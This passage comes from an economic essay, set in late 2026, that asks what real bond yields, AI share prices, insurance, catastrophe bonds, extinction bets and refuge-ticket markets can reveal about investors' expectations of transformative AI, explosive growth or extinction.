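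If shareholders required a premium of only 3%, the same calculation would give growth of less than 5%. Share buybacks can also make dividends per share grow faster than companies' total payouts, because they reduce the number of shares. The 7% describes the AI sector, and the whole economy would grow that fast only once AI accounted for nearly all output. In the model that Wachter and Wachter use for interest rates, a high ratio of the stock market's price to consumption would not be evidence of growth, because the elasticity of intertemporal substitution is 1, which fixes the ratio at 49.5 however likely further booms are.

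The estimate of the first boom is more closely tied to the investment data, but it is also uncertain. In their slides, Wachter and Wachter calculate that it would be between 3.4 and 5.0 if the companies expanded late in the period. Counting smaller data-centre companies would raise it too. It would be lower if some of the spending were preparation for later booms, or if shareholders had become willing to accept a lower return, as they might if they wanted AI shares as insurance. A fall in the required return from 15% to 10% would by itself justify 22% more equipment, and the implied boom would then be 2.2.

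Managers may be wrong, as telecommunications companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They may also overspend because each hopes to win the same customers. The five companies' plans are also not independent of one another. For example, the 2027 estimate for Amazon relies partly on contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it depends in part on those two companies' optimism about their own sales.

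Still, the spending is good evidence that managers expect AI to be a very large business, though one much smaller than the boldest forecasts imply. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Wachter and Wachter translate into 300 million extra workers who produce $52 trillion a year. Reaching that output would take about three further booms, one more than in their highest scenario.

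### Land and commodities

Land and raw materials could become extremely valuable if AI can replace workers but not them, because everything else would get cheaper. Chow and colleagues consider this possible but very uncertain, because AI might find ways to use less of both. Higher interest rates and fear of extinction would also push land prices down, as they do share prices. Commodity prices respond to much more immediate news. For example, oil prices fell on 4 December 2026 because rising US supplies eased worries about the Middle East, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

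### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the US midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). Nvidia was down 9% during the day, and investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending (Reuters, 2026, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*). The Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4% on 25 November (The Irish Times, 2026, *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*). On 4 December, Nvidia lost another 7.8% after news that its quarterly report would be late, and investors learned that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months.

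Most of this news concerned particular companies' profits over the next few years. Nvidia's late report has no bearing on when AI will be able to do most human work. The limits on data centres are more relevant, because less computing power could slow AI progress. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the US capacity expected to open in 2028 at risk. But such a delay would hardly change the chance of transformative AI by 2050.

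AI shares did not all fall together either. On 4 December the main index of chip shares fell by 6.4%, while Anthropic's shares rose by more than 4% to a record, their seventh daily gain in a row, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). Investors who had lost faith in AI altogether would probably have sold Anthropic too. The buyers may have expected Anthropic to take business from OpenAI and its suppliers. By Chen's reasoning, Anthropic's listing also gave households a new way to insure themselves against AI, which could have reduced what they were willing to pay for other AI shares.

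The fall also does not look like fear of extinction, which would have hurt companies of every kind. Five of the S&P 500's 11 sectors did not fall on 4 December, and Xinhua reported that most shares outside technology held up better. The ten-year Treasury yield dropped from 5.08% to 5.02% that day, perhaps because investors had come to expect less growth from AI or because of weak jobs data. The government had reported that the US lost 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected a gain of 85,000, and traders reduced their bets on further interest rate rises.

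The fall is therefore good evidence that investors became less confident about the profits of chip makers and data-centre companies, but very weak evidence about transformative AI. Changes in the companies' spending plans would be more informative. If the five largest spenders kept their 2027 spending at the 2026 level of $755 billion, Wachter and Wachter's method would give a productivity boom of 2.4 instead of 2.7.

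## What probabilities fit the real yields of 2026?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish started from the observation that long-term real interest rates were low, which is no longer true. The US 30-year real yield averaged 1.60% in May 2023 and was around 3% in August 2026. A rise this large is consistent with investors expecting explosive growth or fearing extinction, but it also has more ordinary explanations.

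### How far have real yields risen?

The US government has published a 30-year real yield since February 2010, when it resumed selling 30-year TIPS after a gap of more than eight years. The figures come from bond market price quotations, according to the US Treasury's *Resource Center*. The monthly averages in the table are from FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026).

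| Month | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | 2.16% |
| December 2012 | 0.33% |
| December 2019 | 0.52% |
| November 2021 (lowest) | −0.44% |
| November 2022 | 1.60% |
| May 2023 | 1.60% |
| October 2023 | 2.48% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% |
| September 2025 | 2.49% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% |

At the auction on 20 August 2026, the yield was 2.97%, which is 3.4 percentage points above the low of November 2021. About 60% of that rise had happened by November 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on the 30th. Excitement or alarm about ChatGPT and its successors therefore cannot explain most of the rise.

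Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, described the August yield of around 3% as close to an 18-year high. That comparison goes back to the financial crisis year of 2008, when few people expected a growth explosion. The August yield was the highest at a 30-year TIPS auction since October 2001, when buyers received 3.465%. According to Enna, the August yield would probably have passed 3% if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had not announced the day before that the government would double its buy-backs of long-term bonds. The announcement briefly lowered yields by about nine basis points.

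Ten-year real yields continued to rise after August. They averaged 2.04% in May and 2.64% in September, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) gives official figures of 2.63% for 6 November and 2.92% for 16 November. The 30-year yield exceeded the ten-year yield by about 0.7 points in May and 0.6 points in August, so it was probably above 3% in November. The calculations below use the August auction yield of 2.97%.

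The simplest version of the Ramsey rule predicts a real interest rate of 2.8% without any AI. That was more than a percentage point above the actual rate when Chow and colleagues wrote their post, but it is slightly below today's rate.

### From a yield to a probability

As derived earlier, a probability p of extinction within T years multiplies the price of a bond that pays at the end of year T by 1 − p, if nothing else about people's expectations changes. With continuous compounding, the bond's yield rises from a baseline y₀ to

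y = y₀ − ln(1 − p) / T.

A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would raise the real yield by 0.35 percentage points, which is −ln(0.9), or 0.105, divided by 30. The table shows the increase for other probabilities. These calculations are illustrative and don't estimate what investors believe.

| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Added to a 30-year yield | Added to a ten-year yield |
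|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 points | 0.10 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points | 1.05 points |
| 20% | 0.74 points | 2.23 points |
| 50% | 2.31 points | 6.93 points |
| 90% | 7.68 points | 23.03 points |

A given probability of extinction during a bond's term raises the ten-year yield three times as much as the 30-year yield, because the same risk is spread over a third as many years. If people expected a 10% risk of extinction, all of it within the next ten years, the ten-year yield would rise by 1.05 percentage points and the 30-year yield by 0.35. Fear of near-term extinction should therefore show up most clearly in the yields of shorter bonds.

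Explosive growth has almost the same effect as extinction. Suppose growth is 1% a year for 15 years and then either stays there or jumps to 30%. With log utility, a payment in year 30 is worth only 1.3% as much after 15 years of explosive growth as it would be otherwise. If k stands for this ratio, the formula becomes

y = y₀ − ln(1 − p × (1 − k)) / T.

Extinction is the case in which k is zero. With a baseline of 2%, a 50% chance of the jump to 30% growth gives a 30-year yield of 4.3%, the same to one decimal place as a 50% chance of extinction. If everyone were certain of the jump, the yield would be 16.5%, and if they were certain that 30% growth would begin immediately, it would be 31%.

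A 50% chance of takeoff produces a yield well below the midpoint between 2% and 16.5%, because the calculation averages the bond's possible prices rather than its yields. One unit due in 30 years is worth 0.549 today if growth stays at 1% and 0.007 if it takes off. The average is 0.278, and nearly all of it comes from the case where growth stays at 1%.

The next table shows the increase in a 30-year yield for several possible futures, again with log utility.

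| Future | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction within 30 years | 0.35 | 2.31 | 7.68 | No limit |
| 30% growth from year 15 | 0.35 | 2.27 | 7.31 | 14.5 |
| 10% growth from year 15 | 0.26 | 1.54 | 3.66 | 4.5 |
| 5% growth from year 15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.74 | 2.0 |

A higher γ would bring the growth rows closer to the extinction row, but never above it. However rich explosive growth would make people, a 50% chance of it cannot add more than 2.31 points to a 30-year yield if the other 50% is an ordinary future. The very high interest rates in the 2023 argument therefore require people to be nearly certain of explosive growth. If investors thought it was as likely as not, yields would be at levels the United States has occasionally seen for other reasons.

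### The choice of baseline

Inferring a probability from the 2.97% yield requires knowing what the yield would have been if nobody had heard of transformative AI. The calculations in the table use several possible baselines and assume that any yield above the baseline is due to fear of extinction.

| Baseline | Source of the baseline | Extra yield | Implied chance of extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
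| −0.44% | Low of November 2021 | 3.41 points | 64% |
| 0.52% | December 2019, before the pandemic | 2.45 points | 52% |
| 1.60% | May 2023 | 1.37 points | 34% |
| 2.16% | February 2010 | 0.81 points | 22% |
| 2.80% | Ramsey rule with 1.8% growth | 0.17 points | 5% |
| 3.47% | Auction of October 2001 | None | 0% |

The lowest baseline is hard to defend because central banks were buying large amounts of government debt during the pandemic. A strategist Robertson interviewed said these purchases had held yields down and that their end was one reason yields rose. The Ramsey baseline may be too high because it leaves out precautionary saving. The range is still wide because the baseline is uncertain, so we can learn almost nothing about AI from it.

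Even with a baseline of 1.60%, the extra 1.37 points could come from very different beliefs. Investors might see a 34% chance of extinction, a 34% chance of 30% growth from year 15, or a 75% chance of 5% growth from year 15. Or they might be sure that growth will be 1.4 points faster than they once expected, or 0.7 points faster if γ is 2. All these calculations assume that borrowing, deficits and monetary policy contributed nothing.

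The implied probabilities are not an upper limit either. Investors who also fear a survivable disaster, or who save more because they expect AI to take their jobs, would push yields down, partly offsetting the upward effect of extinction risk.

A more useful approach is to calculate the baseline yield that a particular belief would require. In January 2023 the 30-year real yield averaged 1.42%. If investors had then seen a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years, the yield without that fear would have been −0.89%, lower than any monthly average since the series began. At the current yield of 2.97%, the same belief requires a baseline of 0.66%, within the range of yields in 2019. So the 30-year yield was fairly good evidence in January 2023 that investors did not see a 50% chance of extinction, but it is much weaker evidence now.

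Yields are still hard to reconcile with more extreme beliefs. A 90% chance of extinction within 30 years would require a baseline of −4.7%. With the ten-year yield at 2.92% in November, a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would require a baseline of −4.0%, well below even the −2.4% at which Britain sold its 50-year bond in 2021. Chow and colleagues' stronger claim, that the market was rejecting transformative AI within ten years, therefore holds up better than their claim about the next 30 to 50 years.

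### The smallest risk that yields could reveal

Real yields move a lot even when nothing about AI has changed. The December average of the 30-year real yield changed by at least 0.67 percentage points from the previous year in six of the 12 years from 2011 to 2022. The largest change was 1.82 points, in 2022. An observer could notice a new fear of extinction in yields only if its effect stood out from movements like these.

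The table shows how large a risk would have the same effect as an otherwise unexplained rise in yields.

| Rise in the yield | Chance of extinction within 30 years, from a 30-year bond | Chance of extinction within ten years, from a ten-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 points (the size of the reaction to the August buy-back news) | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 points | 14% | 5% |
| 1 point | 26% | 10% |
| 2 points | 45% | 18% |

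In the 2022 survey that Chow and colleagues cited, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10%. If investors adopted this estimate and treated all of it as the chance of extinction within 30 years, the 30-year yield would rise by 0.35 percentage points, less than it rose between the February and August auctions of 2026. Investors could therefore come to agree with the researchers without anyone being able to tell from the 30-year yield.

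A sudden change is easier to detect than a gradual one. If the yield jumped by 0.35 points within an hour of a frightening announcement, and no other news came out, AI would be the obvious explanation. If the same rise took two years, it would be hard to separate from the effects of elections, wars and inflation reports. When beliefs change gradually, the smallest risk an observer could detect from a 30-year yield is probably between 15% and 25%, and only if they can rule out the usual causes of a rise.

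### Inflation and expected rate increases

Investors' expectations of long-run inflation seem to have changed little as yields rose. Between the end of 2023 and the summer of 2026, the ordinary 30-year Treasury yield rose by 1.14 percentage points, according to DoubleLine's *The Parallel Rise in Real and Nominal Yields*. The real yield accounted for 1.07 points of this and the breakeven inflation rate for 0.07. Much of the news coverage in 2026 nevertheless blamed inflation. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributed the August bond slump to fears that geopolitical turmoil would make supply shocks and inflation more common.

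Inflation can still raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates in response. The effect is larger on shorter bonds. If investors expect the real policy rate to be two percentage points higher than normal for three years, the extra six points average out to 0.6 points a year on a ten-year bond and 0.2 points a year on a 30-year bond.

The rise in real yields in the summer of 2026 looks somewhat like the effect of a few years of tight monetary policy. From May to August, the average ten-year real yield rose by 0.36 percentage points, while the 30-year yield rose by about 0.24. Expectations of transformative AI in the 2040s should have affected the 30-year yield more. Since the end of 2022, however, 30-year yields have risen at least as much as ten-year yields. A few years of tight monetary policy could not cause that unless the rates that investors expect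 later, or the term premium, also rose.

Changes in the premiums on TIPS are also unlikely to explain the whole summer rise. FRED's *10-Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) gives estimates from a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland model that separates the real interest rate from risk premiums and expected inflation. The model's ten-year rate rose by 0.33 percentage points between June and September, while the ten-year TIPS yield rose by 0.46.

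Wars and trade policy have caused some of the more abrupt movements in real yields. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* points to big jumps in TIPS yields after the "Liberation Day" tariffs of April 2025 and the start of the war between the United States and Iran. But the average 30-year real yield rose by only 0.16 percentage points between March and April 2025 and 0.14 points between February and April 2026, so these shocks explain a small part of the rise since 2023.

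### Borrowing by AI companies and governments

The investors and analysts Robertson interviewed saw a leading cause of the rise in borrowing by large AI companies at a time of heavy government spending. Companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. The US government was on course to borrow about $1.9 trillion over the year, or 6% of GDP. Buyers wanted higher returns to take on so much new debt.

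The market for TIPS showed signs of this reluctance. At a sale of ten-year bonds in September, investors bid for 2.24 times the amount on offer, down from an average of 2.43 at the three previous sales (杨, *美国10年期通胀保值国债中标收益率创2008年危机来最高，需求不及预期*). The resulting yield of 2.653% was the highest at such a sale since 2008.

The AMRO study of 14 bond sales by AI companies gives a rough idea of how much their borrowing may have raised real yields. The ten-year real yield rose by an average of 3.1 basis points on the day of each announcement. If none of those rises faded, they would add up to about 43 basis points between January 2023 and October 2026, or a third of the rise in the ten-year real yield. Some probably did fade, but yields may also have risen before the announcements, because investors knew that more borrowing was coming.

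Real yields were also high outside the United States, with British and German ten-year yields around their highest in more than a decade. AI could explain this, since investors can move money between countries and extinction would affect every country. But a portfolio manager told Robertson that spending on defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more in Europe than AI did.

Reuters columnist Mike Dolan gave AI a larger role. He argued that heavy investment and a long-term surge in productivity are both raising estimates of the natural rate, or r*, the short-term real interest rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI companies would invest $7.6 trillion over five years. That is about $1.5 trillion a year, not far below the US budget deficit. Companies will fund some of this investment from their profits, but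 profits spent on data centres can't be lent to others.

The Institute of International Finance and the bank Barclays reached similar conclusions about r*. Dario Perkins, an economist at the research firm TS Lombard, was more doubtful. He found that estimates of r* have closely tracked the share of GDP that goes to wages, which is still falling. He argued that yields probably won't stay high unless workers get a larger share. This resembles the argument that AI could lower rates if its gains go to people who save most of their income.

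### What the event study found

In their August 2026 working paper, Christensen and Rudebusch tested the popular explanations more directly by asking how much of the rise in r* since 2020 happened around news about AI, public finances or monetary policy. They used four models to estimate r* daily as the average short-term real rate that investors expect between five and ten years ahead. All four models use bond prices, and two use only TIPS prices.

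The economists made a list of 52 fiscal events between January 2020 and September 2025, including votes in Congress, election results and official estimates of what new laws would cost. For AI they used 26 dates on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. They then added up the changes in r* on the day of each event, the day before and the day after. If news about AI had caused the rise in r*, much of that rise should have happened on the days around the model releases.

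| Days included | Total change in r*, range of the four estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All days | +96 to +147 basis points | +116 |
| Around fiscal news | +17 to +34 | +23 |
| Around AI releases | −23 to −35 | −28 |
| Around Federal Reserve policy meetings | −6 to −39 | −23 |

The changes run from each estimate's lowest point, in 2020 or 2021, to the end of September 2025. Fiscal news accounts for about a fifth of the rise, though the effect is not statistically significant. Christensen and Rudebusch think this share is probably on the high side, because they counted fiscal events generously. Official projections of federal debt ten years ahead rose by about 20% of GDP over this period, so investors had plenty of fiscal news to react to.

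AI releases were associated with a lower r* in all four estimates. The decline was significant at the 10% level in three of them and was spread fairly evenly over the releases. Ten-year TIPS yields fell by much more, an average of 1.29 basis points a day on the 75 days near a release, or about 97 in total. The difference suggests that much of the fall in yields came from changes in premiums or in the rates investors expected over the next five years.

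Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise in real interest rates a puzzle. They found no evidence that AI had pushed r* up. This may be partly because their estimates of r* rose mostly between 2021 and 2023, and the first AI release on their list was ChatGPT, in November 2022.

Christensen and Rudebusch's results do not refute the commentators who credit AI, for two reasons. First, their data end in September 2025, when the 30-year real yield averaged 2.49%. The yield rose by about half a percentage point between then and August 2026, and AI companies borrowed far more in 2026 than in 2025. Second, a list of model releases leaves out the news that matters most for the borrowing explanation, such as spending plans and bond sales. Christensen and Rudebusch also mention that investors may learn about AI gradually, through earnings calls and rumours.

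The two sets of evidence are compatible. Investors may have lowered their expectations of future real rates when new models came out, while the cost of building data centres pushed yields up on other days. In that case AI contributed to the 2026 rise in yields through competition for capital, not because investors expected explosive growth or extinction. Most of the rise since 2021 came before 2026 and probably had more to do with the end of the pandemic and the monetary tightening that followed.

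### Two months in autumn 2026

Public fear of extinction from AI surged in September 2026, and the average ten-year real yield that month was 0.24 percentage points higher than in August. If fear of extinction within ten years had caused the whole rise, investors would have raised their estimate of that risk by 2.4 percentage points.

Reports from the time give more ordinary reasons. Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, wrote that the sell-off began to accelerate on 23 September, after a very strong early report on the economy. The next day the nominal 30-year yield reached its highest level since 2004. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* attributed investors' anxiety to rising inflation, which might force the Federal Reserve to raise rates. The strong economic report is a better explanation than a general increase in public anxiety, because selling accelerated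 the day it came out. But a small increase in investors' fear of extinction could also have contributed, and nobody could have separated its effect from the rest.

The yield changes in November show the risk of inferring any beliefs from monthly movements. On 5 November, when AI shares fell sharply, the seven-year real yield slipped from 2.51% to 2.46%, according to ALFRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 7-Year Constant Maturity* (2026). This is consistent with investors expecting less growth. But over the next week and a half, the ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 percentage points while worries about AI investment continued.

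In *AI抛售风暴之下，市场交易逻辑从抗通胀转向防经济放缓！* (2026), the Chinese financial news service 智通财经 (Zhitong Caijing) reported that investors had become more concerned about slower growth than about inflation. They had less need for inflation protection, and inflation-linked bonds around the world lost 1.91% of their value during the month, while ordinary government bonds lost 0.43%. The US ten-year breakeven rate fell from 2.36% at the end of October to 2.15%. Real yields rose by 0.29 percentage points in ten days, although by the Ramsey rule lower expected growth should have reduced them. Investors were probably selling TIPS for reasons that the rule leaves out. Someone who attributed the rise to fear of extinction would have concluded that the risk over the next ten years had gone up by almost three percentage points.

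## What can a risk analyst take from market prices?

Analysts have already used real interest rates as evidence about AI. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that AI would do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They got this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, such as the chance of avoiding a war that disrupts chip production. The essay was for a contest whose judges gave probabilities between about 10% and 45%. In an appendix, they cited real interest rates as evidence that investors were sceptical too.

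### Low rates as evidence against AI by 2043

In May 2023 the one-year real interest rate was 1.2%, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called "utterly at odds with AGI being developed in the next 20 years". But the Ramsey rule implies that a one-year rate would be the same whether transformative AI arrived in 2042 or never.

The 30-year rate of 1.6%, which they also cited, is more relevant. Suppose growth stays at 1% until 2043 and then either continues at 1% or jumps to 30%. Assuming log utility, the table shows what the 30-year real yield would have been if there had been no chance of the jump.

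| Investors' chance of 30% growth from 2043 | Baseline needed in May 2023 | Baseline needed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 45% | −0.3% | 1.0% |

In May 2023, a 45% chance required a baseline that the United States had seen only during the pandemic. The low yield was therefore reasonable evidence that investors were less confident than the most confident judge. But it could not help anyone choose between 10% and 0.4%, the disagreement that mattered for the essay. By August 2026, a 45% chance required a baseline of 1.0%, which is unremarkable, so little of that evidence remains.

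Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called the market evidence weak, because investors had been bad at predicting the effects of computers, the internet and mobile phones, and left it out of their 0.4% estimate. An analyst who wants to include it should ask how much more likely the observed yield is if transformative AI is far off than if it is near. Suppose she gives transformative AI by 2043 a 20% chance, and thinks a yield of 1.6% is half as likely if AI will arrive by then, because some investors would have noticed. Her estimate should drop to 11%. If she thinks investors know nothing that she doesn't, it should stay at 20%. Today's yield of about 3% is about equally likely either way, so it should hardly change her estimate.

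The appendix puts more weight on investors with inside knowledge. Anthropic had raised money at a valuation of about $4 billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of $100 trillion a year for ten years would be worth $10 trillion before discounting. They don't account for an extra dollar mattering less in such a rich world. Under log utility, a tenfold rise in output would reduce the figure to $1 trillion, still about 250 times the valuation.

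Later events have weakened this evidence. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about four times investors' valuation of the company in early 2023. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also took Alphabet's reluctance to hire more AI researchers, despite having $115 billion in cash, as a sign that its managers doubted AI would be transformative by 2043. Alphabet has since become one of the biggest spenders on data centres, which by the same reasoning is evidence in the other direction.

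### Which outcomes can prices identify?

Like Chow and colleagues, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected high interest rates before either transformative or deadly AI. Their list of scenarios omits disasters that investors would survive, although fear of such a disaster would usually lower rates.

| Outcome | Expected effect on real rates | Does any asset pay out? | Can prices single it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
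| Explosive growth | Up, unless most of the gains go to people who don't buy safe bonds | Yes, including shares in the companies that gain | Partly, by comparing shares with bonds |
| Survivable disaster | Down if governments repay their debts, up if they default on enough of them | Yes, including insurance and any bonds still honoured | Often, if a contract pays only after that disaster |
| Extinction | Up | No | No, because growth or impatience can raise rates in the same way |

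The exception in the first row comes from *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*. The last row follows because the state price of money after extinction is zero.

Even for survivable disasters, prices are most informative about small ones. The economist Robin Hanson discusses an example in *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*. Two other economists, Pindyck and Wang, built a model in which sudden shocks destroy part of the economy's capital. They chose the frequency and size of the shocks to match US share returns, interest rates and other data from 1947 to 2008. In their model, the probability of at least one shock that destroys more than a fraction L of all capital within T years is

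1 − exp(−λT(1 − L)^α),

where λ is the average number of shocks a year and α determines how rare the large ones are. They found a λ of 0.734 and an α of 23.17, which give a 57% chance of losing at least 15% of capital within 50 years.

When Hanson put larger losses into the same formula, he got a 1.6 in 100,000 chance of losing more than half of all capital within 200 years. With an α of 6.27, which other economists had estimated from past falls in consumption, he got 85%. A risk analyst can learn something from prices about small, frequent shocks, but the estimated chance of a huge one depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

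Hanson accepted that markets would not price extinction, but asked how likely extinction could be if there was almost no chance of losing 95% of capital. The question is fair for disasters that come in all sizes, such as wars. But an AI system that killed everyone might not be an extreme case of anything in the data, and Hanson acknowledged that the formula would miss disasters of a different kind.

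### Why a developer's share price doesn't show the danger

Suppose investors learn that one company's next model has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. Every payment due in ten years loses the same 10% of its value, so an investor gains no protection by selling the developer's shares and buying a supermarket chain's.

The developer's borrowing costs would not single it out either. If its ten-year zero-coupon bonds yielded 6% and the Treasury's yielded 5%, the news would raise the yields to about 7.1% and 6.1%. The gap, which normally reflects how risky lenders think a company is, would still be about one percentage point. This is an inference from a price ratio that Andrews and Farboodi derive but do not apply to individual developers.

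By the same reasoning, recklessness could make a developer's shares more valuable. Suppose that skipping safety tests would raise its profits by 20% if humanity survived, but add a 10% chance of extinction. Its shares would be worth 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08 times as much as before, while all other shares would lose 10%. According to a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), markets are likely to invest too little in reducing extinction risk, partly because competition rewards capability more than safety.

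If AI causes harm but leaves courts and victims in place, victims can sue and the developer's shareholders bear the cost. Investors then have a reason to estimate the risk, and the developer's shares should fall relative to others. If AI wipes out humanity, "there will be no humans left to sue", as Levine (2025) put it in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, so shareholders would not face this liability.

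But liability fails at harms far smaller than extinction. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil called some harms "practically non-compensable". If a company killed a million people, for example, the damages would bankrupt it and most victims' families would get nothing. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but shareholders can lose only what the company is worth, so their expected loss is $1 billion and the share price would reflect about a hundredth of the expected harm.

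Insurance has a similar limit. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), private insurers could cope with catastrophes costing the low tens of billions of dollars, though with difficulty. Larger ones, such as a collapse of critical infrastructure, would be nearly impossible to insure privately.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds to cover more of these losses. Investors earn extra interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If they would lose everything in a disaster, they would buy a one-year bond paying four percentage points more than a safe one only if they thought the chance of disaster was below about 4%. Their estimate would probably be well below that, because they also want to be paid for taking the risk.

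Inferring extinction risk from these prices requires assuming that it is correlated with the risks insurers cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that nobody can sell commercial insurance against extinction, but argues that if smaller catastrophes are correlated with it, preventing them should reduce both risks. An analyst could similarly treat rising premiums as a warning about extinction. This would be reasonable if insurers were worried about, say, developers losing control of their systems, which could also cause extinction, but not if they were worried about fraud.

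Courts could strengthen the connection by awarding punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where an AI system does limited harm but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, suggests such damages. Investors would then have a financial reason to estimate how often a developer's systems came close to disaster. The developer's share price would also depend on how courts judged what might have happened.

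### Bets paid in advance

A bet on extinction can still work as a loan from the sceptic to the pessimist, and a few people have made such bets. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose fears of AI he considered fanciful. Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth".

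Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of 5.5% a year. Caplan therefore saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he could not collect in any of those cases.

The terms of such a bet provide only a rough limit on each person's beliefs. If a pessimist must repay m times the original sum after n years, and could otherwise borrow at a real rate r, the bet is worth taking only if she thinks the chance of extinction is at least

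p = 1 − (1 + r)^n / m.

The table applies this to Yudkowsky's bet and to a similar one with Greg Colbourn, which Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). Colbourn received $250 and must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by the start of 2030. Repayment would double Caplan's money in less than four years. Rounding the term up to four years gives a real return of at least 19% a year.

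| Real rate at which the pessimist could otherwise borrow | Minimum chance of extinction, 2017 bet | Minimum chance of extinction, 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43% | 48% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |

Someone who is impatient or can borrow only at high rates might accept Yudkowsky's terms without any fear of AI. Hanson had made this objection to an earlier version of the idea, pointing out that the different influences on an interest rate are hard to separate. A public figure may also accept poor terms to show that he takes the risk seriously.

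*Loans are bets on doom* points out that a pessimist who borrows money probably plans to spend it, so he may be unable to repay the lender if he is wrong. If Caplan thought there was a 20% chance that Yudkowsky would default, his expected return would fall from 5.5% to 3.7% a year. A 20% chance of extinction would lower it by the same amount, so an observer could not tell which risk Caplan was worried about. Collateral would protect the lender, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to borrow $100 has less to spend before the extinction he expects.

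There is also hardly any trading. Caplan wrote that nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Colbourn did nine years later. Two private deals show that each side accepted certain odds, but they don't produce a market price. With many more traders, the price would be more reliable, but it would still be an interest rate, with all the ambiguities of bond yields.

### Tickets to a refuge

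Hanson suggested a different way to get useful prices before a disaster. In *Refuge Markets*, he proposed selling tickets for places in shelters that could survive a wide range of catastrophes. Each ticket would be valid on certain dates, and people could buy and resell it years ahead. A ticket would be valuable because it improves the holder's chance of survival, so nobody would have to collect money after the disaster.

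The price of a refuge ticket would also depend on how rich people were and on interest rates. Hanson therefore wanted each refuge to have a matching resort, equally basic but with little protection. In *Compare Refuge, Resort*, his main indicator of danger was the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket. Both tickets are for the same dates, so a change in impatience should affect them equally.

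To turn this ratio into a probability, an analyst has to estimate what people would pay for safety. Suppose a resort stay is worth $1,000 and a refuge ticket costs twice as much. If buyers would pay $1 million for a place once disaster struck, the extra $1,000 implies about a 0.1% chance of disaster on those dates. If they would pay $10 million, the implied chance is only 0.01%.

Other influences are harder to remove. Ticket holders might not reach the refuge in time, or its managers might turn them away. A commenter on Hanson's first post expected people in power to confiscate the tickets as a crisis approached. Hanson replied to this kind of concern that buyers need only a substantial chance of getting in. He added that unreliable refuges would distort comparisons between policies only if the policies affected the refuges' reliability. To deal with thin trading, he proposed subsidising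 a market maker, a trader who always offers to buy and sell.

The main difficulty with AI is that a refuge might not help. Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* notes that the tickets are relevant only to disasters that shelters can protect against. If a hostile AI would kill people in refuges and resorts alike, fear of it would not raise the ratio. The ratio could even fall while the total danger stayed the same, if people became less worried about pandemics and more worried about AI. Refuge tickets might therefore provide useful information about engineered viruses but very little about a hostile superintelligence.

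### Bets on earlier events

Most bets about AI settle on something that should happen while people are still alive to collect. In the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, agreed on 15–16 August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not.

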